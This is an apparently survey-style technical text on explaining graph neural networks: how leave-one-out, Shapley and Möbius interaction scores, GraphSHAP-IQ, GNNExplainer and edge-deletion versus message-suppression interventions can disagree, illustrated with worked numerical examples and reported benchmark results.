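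Methods with access to the model's internals can score individual walks at any depth. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier methods needed exponential time to find the most relevant walks, and presents algorithms that do so in polynomial time.

### When routes cancel

The contributions of two routes can also have opposite signs. If the weight of p–b in model 1 is changed from 1 to −3, the source p contributes 3 through a and −3 through b. The source q still contributes 1 and 3, so the output is 4.

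| Perturbation | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | |
| Mask p | 4 | 0 |
| Delete b | 4 | 0 |
| Mask p and delete b | 1 | −3 |

Both p and b score zero, although p sends a signal of size 3 along each of its routes and b relays signals from both sources. b scores zero because the −3 from p cancels the 3 from q. This cancellation is visible only with the joint run, where the formula gives 4 − 4 − 4 + 1 = −3 for the missing route.

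The zero for p is correct, because changing p's feature to any value leaves the output unchanged, but the network does not ignore p. Small scores can be misleading in the same way. Two routes with contributions of 100 and −99 give a score of 1, so a leave-one-out score sets no upper limit on how much signal travels along the routes.

Cancellation between two different sources is easier to detect. He and colleagues trained a one-layer linear network to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. If a target has one red and one blue neighbour, their effects cancel in the output, but masking each neighbour separately shows one positive and one negative contribution. When both contributions come from the same source, masking the sources separately can't reveal them.

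Methods that score routes can also miss one of two routes whose effects cancel. Li and colleagues treat an xPath explanation as invalid if blocking the route leaves the label unchanged and makes it more probable. A reader would then see the route that supports the prediction but not the one that opposes it.

### Do hidden routes matter?

For a fixed graph and a single target, an explanation does not need to distinguish between routes if no change of features can reveal the difference. Models 1 and 2 always agree at t, so an analyst who only wants to know what would happen there if p had different features needs only $C_p$.

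However, the features are only part of the input. Schnake and colleagues regard the graph as the "true" input, because it enters the computation at every layer, while the features enter only at the first. They warn that an attribution to the initial features may reflect a node's importance in the first layer alone. Once the graph changes, models 1 and 2 come apart:

| Change to the graph | Model 1 | Model 2 |
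|---|---|---|
| Remove the edge from p to a | Output falls from 8 to 5 | Output falls from 8 to 7 |
| Remove a | Output falls to 4, of which p supplies 1 | Output falls to 4, of which p supplies 3 |

The models would also give different outputs for other nodes in the same graph. A graph neural network applies the same multipliers everywhere, so a target with one source, one relay and an edge of the same type as p–a between them would get an output of 3 from model 1 and 1 from model 2. Knowing which route a model relies on here therefore helps predict how it will behave elsewhere.

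Edges are removed in practice in edge unlearning, which aims to make a trained network forget a particular link. *Lethe* (2026) evaluates methods for doing this. To select easier and harder cases, it measures how much message passing surrounds each edge by adding up the weights of all walks through the edge in a $k$-layer GCN, leaving out the weight of the edge itself. This measure depends on the graph and not on the trained model, so it would give the edge from p to a the same value in models 1 and 2, although removing that edge lowers the output by 3 in one and by 1 in the other. Such a measure can show which routes are available, but not how heavily a given model uses them.

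*Explaining GNN over Evolving Graphs using Information Flow* (2021) tries to explain why a trained network's prediction changes when the graph gains edges but its nodes and features stay the same. It attributes the change to paths through the computation graph, on the grounds that scores for the new edges alone miss details of how the flow of information changed. One new edge can create many walks, each of which may combine it with different older edges.

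*A Differential Geometric View and Explainability of GNN on Evolving Graphs* (2024) tests a path-based method, AxiomPath-Convex, on graphs that gain edges, lose them or both. On node classification, it matched or beat the alternatives on every dataset, with clear gains in six settings. GNNExplainer and DeepLIFT always failed to find the paths behind the change, and plain gradients sometimes failed. This is good evidence that explanations of a fixed graph do not transfer to a changing one. It is weaker evidence of how well these methods explain static graphs, which is what they were designed to do.

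### A model without relays

One way to separate the contributions of different sources is to build a network in which no node relays information from other nodes. *Learning Interpretable Tumor Microenvironment Representations by Fitting Pan-Cancer Cell State–Niche Correlation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for tumour tissue. Its model, GITIII-scale, has about 2.3 billion parameters and was trained on 4.25 million cells. The model uses the cells around a given cell, called the senders, to predict how far the gene activity of that cell, the receiver, departs from the average for its cell type.

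Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to stacking layers, because a neighbour's message then also carries signals from cells further away, and the signal from one distant cell can reach the receiver through several neighbours.

GITIII-scale avoids this by connecting each receiver directly to its 49 nearest cells. For each sender $j$ and receiver $i$, it combines the gene activity of both cells, the distance between them and whether they touch into a single vector. From this vector it computes an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}^{(g)}$ and a value $v_{ij}^{(g)}$ for each gene $g$. The prediction is

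$$\hat z_i^{(g)} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{(g)}\, v_{ij}^{(g)}$$

and each term is the influence of one sender on one gene. The steps that produce the vector can be highly nonlinear, because they handle each pair of cells separately. No further step follows the sum. If the model squared the sum of two messages $m_1$ and $m_2$, for instance, the result would contain the term $2m_1m_2$, which belongs to neither sender alone.

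This design cannot represent joint effects, such as a signal that acts only when a second type of cell is also present. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Xiao and colleagues trained a second output that lets the pair vectors interact before it makes a prediction. Its average correlation with the measured gene activity was 0.1934, compared with 0.1902 for the additive output, and they conclude that exact decomposition loses almost no accuracy. But both outputs use the same pair vectors, and neither passes signals through relays. The comparison therefore shows that ruling out joint effects barely reduced accuracy in this model, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a network with several rounds of message passing would have gained.

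Without relays, each receiver also needs direct access to many cells. When Xiao and colleagues reduced the neighbourhood from 49 senders to 10, the share of variance that the model's representation explained on a breast cancer sample fell from 0.168 to 0.102.

The influences are not leave-one-out scores either. The attention weights for each gene add up to one across the senders, so removing one sender changes the weights of the rest. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe an influence as a sender's contribution in the context of the neighbourhood where it appears.

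In a case study, the VEGFR2 pathway, a known driver of blood-vessel cell growth, ranked as the signalling pathway most closely associated with that growth. This is encouraging, but it doesn't directly test the influences of individual senders, because the ranking comes from a separate regression on measured gene activity. The influences mainly give that regression an estimate of how signals weaken with distance.

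Xiao and colleagues caution that the decomposition measures association and that establishing real effects requires laboratory experiments. The tissue may also contain relays, which the model does not, where one cell changes a second, which then changes the receiver. In that case, the sum has a term for each of the two cells but none for the route between them.

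## When the effect of one neighbour depends on another

GITIII-scale avoids relays, but it can separate its senders' contributions only because it applies no further step after summing their messages. If a network applies a nonlinear step to the sum of the neighbours' messages, the effect of each neighbour depends on which others are present. This can happen even in a single-layer network, where there is only one route from each neighbour.

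### A ceiling and a threshold

Suppose a target has two neighbours, a and b, whose features are both 1, and the baseline value is 0. The network might combine them in either of these ways:

- A ceiling, $\min(1, a+b)$: one neighbour is enough, and the other adds nothing.
- A threshold, $\max(0, a+b-1)$: the output stays at 0 until both neighbours are present.

A fraud detector with a ceiling would flag an account with one suspicious contact, while a detector with a threshold would flag it only if it had two. A ReLU unit can produce either function. The threshold is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, and the ceiling is $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$.

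| | Ceiling | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both neighbours | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only a, or only b | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out scores of a and b | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values of a and b | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Interaction of a and b | −1 | +1 |

Masking both neighbours lowers the output by 1 in either case, but the leave-one-out scores add up to 0 under the ceiling and 2 under the threshold. An analyst who masked one neighbour at a time would conclude that neither matters under the ceiling and that each accounts for the whole output under the threshold.

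The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the neighbours can arrive. Under the ceiling, the first to arrive raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Under the threshold, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each neighbour therefore gets ½ in both networks, and the values add up to the correct total. Each would also get ½ under the plain average $(a+b)/2$, where neither neighbour's effect depends on the other, so the Shapley values do not show how the neighbours work together.

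The interaction formula from the linear examples distinguishes all three functions. It gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the ceiling, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the threshold and 0 for the average. Muschalik and colleagues describe negative values as redundancy and positive values as synergy.

Gradient methods have the same problem. With both features at 1, the ceiling has a slope of 0 and the threshold has a slope of 1, so Input×Gradient gives the same scores as leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between the baseline and the actual input and, like the Shapley value, gives each neighbour ½ in both networks.

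A negative interaction can also occur when one neighbour blocks the signal from another. For example, b blocks a if the network computes $\max(0, a-b)$. The output is then 1 with a alone and 0 in the other three cases, so the interaction is again −1. The leave-one-out scores are 0 for a and −1 for b, so an analyst needs the individual scores as well as the interaction to tell blocking from redundancy.

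### Three or more neighbours

For a group $S$ of any size, the Möbius interaction is

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, \nu(T)$$

where $\nu(T)$ is the output when only the nodes in $T$ keep their features. It measures what the group contributes beyond the contributions of all its smaller subgroups.

These numbers become hard to interpret as groups grow. If the combined effect of three neighbours is capped at 1, as in $\min(1, a+b+c)$, each neighbour has a value of 1, each pair −1 and the group of three +1. These add up to the correct total, 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The group's +1 corrects for redundancy that the three pairs count too often, and doesn't mean that the three neighbours are in synergy.

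Muschalik and colleagues therefore use Shapley interactions, which report groups only up to a chosen size $k$ and distribute the interactions of larger groups among the smaller ones. With $k=1$ the result is the ordinary Shapley value, which divides each group's interaction equally among its members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

For the ceiling with three neighbours, this gives 1 − ½ − ½ + ⅓ = ⅓ each.

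With $k=2$, there are several ways to distribute the rest. The k-SII index gives each neighbour ⅚ and each pair −½, while the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index leaves each neighbour at 1 and gives each pair −⅔. Both sets of scores add up to 1 and show redundancy, but pair scores are comparable only if they come from the same index.

### Masking nodes as a cooperative game

Computing every interaction by brute force takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ nodes, which is about a billion for a molecule with 30 atoms. Muschalik and colleagues' method, GraphSHAP-IQ, computes the same values with far fewer runs by using the structure of the graph and the network.

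It explains predictions about whole graphs, such as whether a molecule is mutagenic (causes mutations in DNA). A network that makes such predictions needs a readout, which pools the final states of all nodes into one vector and computes the output from it.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, in which players form coalitions and each coalition earns a payout. In GraphSHAP-IQ, the players are the nodes, and a coalition is the set of nodes that keep their features. All other nodes receive the graph's average feature vector, and the edges stay in place. The payout is the network's pre-softmax score for the class it originally predicted.

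This is feature masking applied to every possible group. Muschalik and colleagues mask features instead of cutting out subgraphs because networks that learn from complete structures, such as molecules, perform poorly on isolated pieces of them.

### Why distant nodes do not interact

After $\ell$ layers, the state of a node depends only on the nodes within $\ell$ hops, its receptive field. If a group $S$ includes a node j outside the receptive field of node i, the interaction of $S$ in the state of i is zero. The subsets of $S$ form pairs that differ only in whether they include j. Masking j does not change the state of i, so the state is the same for both subsets in a pair. Their terms have opposite signs in the Möbius formula and cancel.

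If the pooling step and the output layer are both linear, a group's interaction in the output is a weighted sum of its interactions in the individual node states, so it can be non-zero only if at least one node's receptive field contains the whole group.

A nonlinear readout breaks this rule. For example, two atoms at opposite ends of a large molecule might have final states $h_1$ and $h_2$, each equal to 1 but dropping to 0 when its atom is masked. If the readout computes $\max(0, h_1+h_2-1)$, which is the threshold function again, the atoms have an interaction of +1 although they never exchange a message. A softmax would also create such interactions, so the game has to use the scores from before the softmax.

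Muschalik and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on a dataset of mutagenic molecules, once with a linear readout and once with a nonlinear one. The two versions performed similarly, and their explanations in terms of single atoms and small groups were also similar, but the nonlinear version had interactions that extended beyond the receptive fields. Several other Shapley-based methods implicitly assume that such interactions are negligible, and this experiment is a reason to check that assumption for each model.

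Predicting for a single target node requires no readout, so only groups inside the target's receptive field can interact, whatever nonlinear steps follow its final state. This assumes that nodes are perturbed by masking their features. In a GCN, deleting a node one hop beyond the field can still affect the target by changing the weight on a message from a node inside the field.

### The algorithm and its cost

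GraphSHAP-IQ has four steps:

1. Find the receptive field of each node and collect all subsets of each field.
2. Run the network once for each collected subset, masking all other nodes.
3. Compute the Möbius interaction of each subset from these outputs.
4. Convert the results into Shapley values or Shapley interactions of the chosen size.

The third step needs no additional runs, because every subset of a collected set is also in the collection. If $N_i$ is the receptive field of node $i$ and $n_{\max}$ the size of the largest field, the number of runs is at most

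$$\sum_i 2^{|N_i|} \le n \cdot 2^{n_{\max}}.$$

The cost grows in proportion to the number of nodes but exponentially with the size of the fields. For 30 nodes in a row, each linked to the next, the exact numbers are:

| Layers | Largest receptive field | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 nodes | 116 |
| 2 | 5 nodes | 432 |
| 3 | 7 nodes | 1,600 |
| 10 | 21 nodes | 11,534,336 |
| Brute force | | 1,073,741,824 |

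A row is a favourable case because each layer adds only two nodes to a field. If every node has four neighbours, a field has at most 21 nodes with two layers and 85 with three. A field of 85 nodes would require $2^{85}$ runs, which is infeasible.

Molecules are fairly close to the favourable case. For one molecule with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs. Muschalik and colleagues calculated the cost for eight chemical datasets and networks of one to three layers. Some graphs had more than 100 nodes and would have needed over $10^{30}$ runs by brute force, but many of them needed fewer than $10^5$ with one or two layers. These are the reported speed-ups for four of the datasets:

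| Dataset | Average number of nodes | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COX2 | 41.2 | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |
| BZR | 35.8 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | 10⁵ | 10⁴ | 10² |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 10⁵ | 10³ | 10² |

A large speed-up does not always make the computation practical. Brute force needs about $5.5 \times 10^{11}$ runs for a graph with 39 nodes, so a hundredfold speed-up would still leave more than five billion. The PROTEINS graphs are also much denser than the COX2 graphs, and density was a good predictor of the amount of computation needed.

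The restriction to shallow networks with linear readouts may matter less than it sounds. The networks' accuracy was comparable to published benchmarks, and adding layers did not reliably improve it. A GCN that detects benzene rings reached 90.4% with three layers and 90.6% with six.

### What the interactions looked like

A benzene ring needs all six of its carbon atoms. In a 21-atom molecule that the network correctly classified as containing benzene, the largest positive Möbius interaction was between exactly the six ring atoms. This resembles the threshold function with six inputs. If the ring's contribution came only from this interaction, each atom's leave-one-out score would equal the whole contribution, and the scores would add up to six times the actual effect.

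Pyridine has the same ring as benzene, but with a nitrogen atom in place of one carbon. The network correctly classified it as not benzene. The nitrogen atom had a Möbius interaction of zero on its own but non-zero scores in pairs with the neighbouring carbons, so it affected the prediction only in combination with other atoms. In a mutagenic molecule, the interactions within the nitro groups (a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms) contributed more than the nitrogen atoms alone.

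Muschalik and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated water supply with 32 nodes, where a graph neural network predicts how far chlorine has spread. The scores that mattered were mostly those of single nodes, and importance spread through the pipes over time with the flow of water.

These examples agree with what chemists and engineers would expect, but there are only a few of them. The method always gives exact numbers for the game it defines, but the quality of that game depends on the baseline, as with any feature masking.

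### Approximating the interactions

When the receptive fields are too large, GraphSHAP-IQ can limit the size of the groups it evaluates. It computes exactly every interaction up to size $\lambda$ that can be non-zero. For each receptive field larger than $\lambda$, it makes one more run and assigns the unexplained remainder to the field as a whole. A final correction makes the total equal the prediction. The result is exact if $\lambda$ is at least $n_{\max}-1$, because each of the largest fields is then missing only one interaction, which equals the unexplained remainder.

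Muschalik and colleagues compared GraphSHAP-IQ with general-purpose sampling methods, giving each method the same number of runs. GraphSHAP-IQ was more accurate where most of the interactions involved small groups. The sampling methods, except permutation sampling, also improved when they started by setting to zero any interactions that must be zero. This helps only with interactions between nodes, not with Shapley values, because every node lies in some receptive field.

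The comparison required exact answers, so it used only graphs for which computing one took at most 10,000 runs, or 32,768 on one dataset. It therefore provides little evidence about dense graphs and deep networks, where an approximation would be most useful.

### Sets of nodes, not routes

An exact interaction between two sources shows that their signals affect each other's contribution somewhere in the network, but it doesn't show where the signals meet. Suppose p and q both have edges to two relays, a and b, which both have an edge to the target t. Each relay adds up its messages, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, and t adds the results. In one model, the edges into a have weight 1 and those into b have weight 0. In another model, these weights are swapped. The interaction between p and q is the same in both models, although their signals meet at a in the first and at b in the second.

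Both models compute $\max(0, p+q-1)$, so p and q have an interaction of +1 in each. The signals from p and q meet at a in one model and at b in the other, but GraphSHAP-IQ gives identical results for both because it changes only features.

Two neighbours' messages can meet at the same unit even when their interaction is zero. For example, if the sum at a ReLU unit stays positive in every masked run, the unit behaves like a linear function and the interaction disappears.

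### Grouping edges before removing them

Choosing the groups in advance and scoring only those takes less computation. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method, SeeExplainer, for graph classification. Its motivating example is the nitro group, whose edges together have a meaning that they lack separately.

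SeeExplainer first divides the graph into clusters, which the paper calls granular balls. It takes the $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most neighbours as centres and assigns the other nodes to them by searching outwards from the centres. It then tries to split each cluster around its two best-connected nodes, and keeps the split if the two parts' edge-to-node ratios add up to more than the original cluster's ratio.

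Once no cluster splits any further, the method removes each cluster and each edge between clusters, one at a time, and records the change in output. The explanation consists of all clusters and edges whose removal changes the output by more than the average change from removing a single edge.

The result has two problems as a measure of joint effects. The clusters depend only on the graph, so two models with very different interactions would get the same groups. A cluster can also pass the test when its edges don't interact. If three edges each contribute 1 independently and removing an average edge lowers the output by 1, removing all three lowers it by 3, which is well above the average.

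Chen and colleagues use "synergistic" in their title for a group that contributes more than the sum of its edges' separate contributions, measured by removal. This describes the ceiling, where removing both neighbours lowers the output by 1 and the separate removals add up to 0, but Muschalik and colleagues would call that redundancy. They would use "synergy" for the threshold, where removing both neighbours lowers the output by less than the sum of the separate removals.

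Chen and colleagues report that SeeExplainer performed best in all 20 combinations of ten datasets and two architectures. They measure fidelity as the output for the explanation alone minus the output for the rest of the graph. On the Mutagenicity dataset with a GCN, SeeExplainer scored 87.7, compared with 57.7 for the next best method, EiG-Search. The smallest gap was on DHFR with a GCN, at 55.3 to 54.4.

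These are averages over five levels of sparsity, which is meant to control how much of the graph an explanation leaves out. SeeExplainer's fidelity is nearly the same at all five levels because its own threshold determines what it keeps. A larger explanation can easily get a higher score, so some of SeeExplainer's advantage may come from the size of its explanations.

In another test, they kept only the clusters or only the edges between them. In 11 of the 20 combinations, the full explanation had a higher fidelity than the sum of the two partial ones, which they interpret as synergy. But this also happens without any interaction. If two parts each contribute ½ to an output of 1, each part alone has a fidelity of ½ − ½ = 0, while the two together have a fidelity of 1. The high scores may mean that SeeExplainer finds useful subgraphs, but they are not evidence that it does so by detecting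 interactions.

### Neighbours that matter but score zero

Under the ceiling, masking one neighbour at a time gives zero to two neighbours that matter together. GNNExplainer can avoid this mistake because it adjusts its mask for all edges jointly. But keeping neighbour a alone is enough to preserve the prediction, and the penalties on large masks and intermediate mask values favour keeping only one neighbour. The method would therefore tend to give one neighbour a value near 1 and the other a value near 0, and which neighbour gets the higher value would depend on the random starting values.

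GNNExplainer also gives zero to neighbours that count against the prediction. He and colleagues showed this in 2025 by rerunning a 2021 experiment by Faber and colleagues. The experiment uses the one-layer linear network that predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. Each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are grey. The network makes no errors on the test graph.

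For a target that the network classifies as having more red neighbours, GNNExplainer keeps the edges from red neighbours and gives values near zero to edges from blue and grey ones. Weakening a blue neighbour's edge raises the predicted probability of red, so gradient descent pushes its mask value down. A grey neighbour's edge hardly affects the prediction, so its value falls mainly because of the size penalty. The mask alone doesn't show whether a neighbour with a low value opposes the prediction or is irrelevant to it.

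He and colleagues compared the mask with a much simpler rule, which gives an edge 1 if its gradient is above a small positive cut-off and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.9979, where 1 would mean they are proportional. In this setting, GNNExplainer therefore does little more than identify which gradients are positive, and it loses their size.

Running GNNExplainer again with the target class reversed recovers the opposing neighbours, because it then keeps the edges from blue neighbours. Subtracting the second mask from the first gave a result with a similarity of 0.9741 to the raw gradients. This works less well with more than two classes. When He and colleagues added green nodes, even the raw gradients no longer marked the other colours as negative, because the network could learn the evidence for each class separately.

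The match with the simple rule is also weaker in more complex networks, falling to 0.8472 for a four-layer network that predicts the distance to the nearest infected node. The theory for multilayer networks assumes that an edge's gradient keeps the same sign for every mask value between 0 and 1. On real data, this held for most edges in node classification, but in graph classification almost all the gradients changed sign. The analysis also treats edges one at a time, a limitation He and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't cover cases like the ceiling, where the best value for one edge depends on another.

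An older benchmark, *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues, 2023), revealed a different source of zeros. It tested how well six explainers rank neighbours by deleting neighbours in steps of 10%, starting with those ranked most important, and measuring the share of targets that kept their original class. This share should fall quickly if the ranking is good. The benchmark also repeated the test in the opposite order, because the first test deletes the lowest-ranked neighbours only after all the others are gone. Two further versions of the test measured changes in probability instead of class.

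The tests used two-layer GCNs and GATs on the citation graphs Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer. For the GCN with self-loops on Cora, the average share of unchanged predictions was 0.74 for GNNExplainer, about 0.80 for four gradient methods and 0.88 for PGExplainer, which trains a separate network to produce edge masks. The gradient methods, which differed very little from one another, were better at identifying unimportant neighbours when the test measured probabilities. Larger comparisons have since made the rankings mainly of historical interest, but the results for networks without self-loops are still instructive.

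For these networks, Llorente and colleagues deleted every neighbour with a non-zero score and compared the result with deleting all neighbours. If a method had found every neighbour that matters, the two shares of unchanged predictions should be about the same:

| | Cora, GCN | CiteSeer, GCN | PubMed, GCN | Cora, GAT | CiteSeer, GAT | PubMed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with a non-zero gradient deleted | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
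| All neighbours deleted | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

A version of GNNExplainer that masks nodes instead of edges had almost the same results as the gradient methods. All of them gave a score of exactly zero to neighbours whose deletion changes many predictions. PGExplainer matched the bottom row but ranked the neighbours poorly.

Llorente and colleagues attribute the failure to how gradients flow in networks without self-loops. In a two-layer network without self-loops, a relay's own features may not affect the target, as in models 1 and 2, in which case the gradient with respect to them is zero. But deleting the relay also removes the signals it passes on. Where edges run both ways, these include the target's own signal, which the relay sends back to it.

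This would also explain why the gap is so much smaller for GAT. In GAT, a relay's features help set the attention weights on the messages it receives, so they affect what it passes on even if they never reach the target themselves.

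## How removing one neighbour changes the weight of the others

A neighbour's presence can affect the weights on other neighbours' messages in a GAT, a GCN or a plain mean. Removing such a neighbour changes the output both because its message is gone and because the remaining messages count for more or less than before. Whoever removes a neighbour has to decide whether the other weights should adjust, and this decision can reverse the sign of the neighbour's score.

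### Three ways to remove a message

Suppose a target node averages the messages from its three neighbours, 6, 3 and 3, so its output is 4. An analyst wants to know how much one of the neighbours sending a 3 contributes.

| Intervention | Calculation | Output | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural deletion: remove the edge | (6 + 3)/2 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Message suppression: set the message to zero | (6 + 3 + 0)/3 | 3 | 1 |
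| Replacement: put the average message, 4, in its place | (6 + 3 + 4)/3 | 4.33 | −0.33 |

Structural deletion removes the edge and recomputes everything that depends on it, so the mean now divides by two. The output rises because the removed message, 3, was below the average. Message suppression still divides by three, as if the neighbour were present and sent a zero. The deletion score therefore reflects what the network would compute without the connection, while the suppression score reflects what it would compute if the connection remained but carried nothing.

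Replacement substitutes a baseline value for a message. In the software library PyTorch Geometric, GraphMask does this by adding a replacement vector to each masked message, in proportion to how strongly it masks that message (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer*).

### When deletion and suppression agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that structural deletion and message suppression give the same output if every layer meets two conditions:

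- Adding a message of zero never changes the aggregate. This is true of a sum but not of a mean, where the zero still counts in the denominator.
- The weight on each remaining edge does not depend on which other edges exist.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Both interventions start from the same node features, so the messages in the first layer are the same. The surviving edges carry these messages with the same weights, and the removed edges add nothing. Every node therefore has the same state under both interventions after the first layer, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

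GIN meets both conditions because it sums its neighbours' states with a weight of 1. If the messages are 6, 3 and 3, either intervention on a message of 3 lowers the sum from 12 to 9, although replacing that message with 4 would raise it to 13. GCN also uses a sum, but its weight $1/\sqrt{d_v d_w}$ depends on the number of neighbours at each end of the edge. In GATv2, a revised version of GAT, removing an edge takes a term out of the softmax denominator, which raises the weights of the remaining neighbours.

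If a layer adds up weighted messages, the gap between the two interventions in the first layer is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u \text{ remaining}} \big(c'_{uv} - c_{uv}\big)\, m_{uv}$$

where $m_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$, $c_{uv}$ is its original weight and $c'_{uv}$ is its weight after structural deletion. The removed message does not appear in the formula, so the gap comes entirely from the messages that survive. A mean of three messages is a sum with weights of 1/3, which rise to 1/2 after the deletion. The gap is (1/2 − 1/3)(6 + 3) = 1.5, the difference between 4.5 and 3. In later layers the messages themselves differ too, and the formula no longer applies.

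A large shift in the weights doesn't always produce a large gap. If the weights on two messages of 1 and −1 both rise by 2, the effects on the weighted sum cancel.

Di Mauro and colleagues also removed every possible set of edges from a small graph and recorded the largest gap in the output of several untrained networks. One of these was GraphSAGE, an architecture that can use either a sum or a mean:

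| Architecture | Ignores zero messages | Weights independent of other edges | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with a mean | no | yes | 0.410 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |

### Building a ranking one way and testing it the other

Explanation methods often compute their scores by removing or weakening edges. An evaluator then removes the top-ranked edges to see how far the output falls. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether it matters if the method and the evaluator use different interventions.

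The experiments used GIN, GCN and GATv2 networks trained to classify whole graphs from nine datasets, though GATv2 was not trained on all nine. Each combination of dataset and architecture had 40 models, with ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers. Up to 50 test graphs were explained for each model.

The explanations came from Integrated Gradients applied to edges. Each edge has a gate that opens from 0 to 1, and the edge's score adds up the gradient along the way. In the structural version, the gate acts before the network computes its normalisation or attention, so a partly closed gate also affects the weights on other edges. In the message version, the gate multiplies the finished message. Each version produces a ranking of the edges, and both rankings went through both tests. The measure was the area under the curve of the drop in the predicted class's pre-softmax score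 as the evaluator removes up to half of the edges.

On all nine GIN datasets, the two tests agreed to within 0.00001, as the theory predicts. For GCN and GATv2, 11 combinations remained after Di Mauro and colleagues excluded the Tox21 dataset, on which the networks had learned too little. These are five of them:

| Dataset and architecture | Lead of the structural ranking under structural deletion | Lead of the message ranking under message suppression | Sum |
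|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

A positive sum means that a ranking's relative performance improves when the test matches the way the ranking was built. Di Mauro and colleagues call this an interaction, but the term refers to the test scores, not to interactions between neighbours. The sum was clearly positive in 10 of the 11 combinations. In nine of these, each ranking also beat the other under its own intervention. In the tenth, Synth-Dist, the message ranking did better under both tests.

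On BA-2Motifs, the sum was positive for two layers (0.43) and negative for four (−0.92), and the average was too uncertain to determine its sign. The average became positive when Di Mauro and colleagues treated the two directions of an edge as one unit. This choice also changes what it means to remove an edge, because messages can still travel in the other direction if only one is removed. When the predicted class's score was measured relative to the other classes, the sum was positive in nine combinations instead of ten.

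The GIN results strongly support the theory, since any error in the procedure would probably have produced a gap. The evidence for GATv2 is weaker because it comes from only three datasets, all of molecules. Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that either intervention is correct, that a larger drop means a better explanation, or that their results rank explainers. They recommend reporting which intervention a test used, and trying both if the question doesn't determine which one to use.

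### GNNExplainer under both interventions

GNNExplainer's edge mask can act before or after the network computes its weights. The PyTorch Geometric version masks the message after normalisation, so it uses message suppression. Di Mauro and colleagues built a structural version for comparison.

The results were weaker than for Integrated Gradients. Each version did better under its own intervention in only four of the 11 combinations. Testing the PyTorch Geometric ranking alone under both message suppression and structural deletion gave clearly different drops in the pre-softmax score in seven combinations. The drop was larger under message suppression in five of these and under structural deletion in two, so a fixed adjustment can't correct for the choice of intervention.

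This comparison is hard to interpret because GNNExplainer is unstable. Restarting it on the same graph often gave a very different ranking, and in a separate trial there was no sign that the rankings had settled even after 1,600 optimisation steps. Di Mauro and colleagues used 100 steps and five restarts, and they describe this part of the study as exploratory.

### Deleting a node from a GCN

The same choice arises when an analyst deletes a node, because its edges disappear with it. In the two-layer GCN on the square, deleting relay a lowered the output from 18 to 11 when all other weights stayed at 1/3. If the GCN recomputes those weights, the self-loops of s and t rise to 1/2, and their edges to b rise to $1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.41. The larger weights on the remaining signals make up for the whole loss, and the output is 18.12.

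| Deleted or masked node | Feature masking with zero | Node deletion, weights fixed | Node deletion, weights recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 6 | 6 | 0.81 |
| a | 2 | 7 | −0.12 |
| b | 4 | 9 | 2.94 |

These leave-one-out scores rank the three nodes in three different orders. Node a relays 5 units of signal to the target, but its score is slightly negative when the weights adjust.

*Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) gives this calculation in a general form. If $\hat A$ is the matrix of GCN weights and $\hat A_{-v}$ is the same matrix recomputed without the edges of node $v$, then deleting $v$ changes the node states after $k$ linear layers by

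$$\Delta(-v) = \big(\hat A_{-v}^{\,k} - \hat A^{\,k}\big)\,X.$$

The paper uses a formula to estimate how a trained model's parameters would change if a node were missing from the training graph. The formula compares the complete weight matrices with and without the node, so the difference combines the loss of the node's signals with the reweighting of the other nodes' signals.

Masking a neighbour's features changes the aggregation weights in a GAT but not in a GCN. In the attention example with the values 1, 2 and 6 for t, a and b, the weights were 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and the result was 2.75. Suppressing a's message without changing the weights gives 1.75, while deleting its edge gives 3.5 because t and b then get weights of 1/2 each. Setting a's feature to zero also changes its attention score. If that score falls to 0, all three weights become 1/3 and the result is 2.33. So a contributes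 1, −0.75 or 0.42, depending on the intervention.

### Masking also shrinks the messages

Message suppression keeps the other weights fixed, but Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *NICE* that multiplying a message by a number below 1 both removes some of its information and reduces the total size of the messages in the network. A change in the output could come from either effect.

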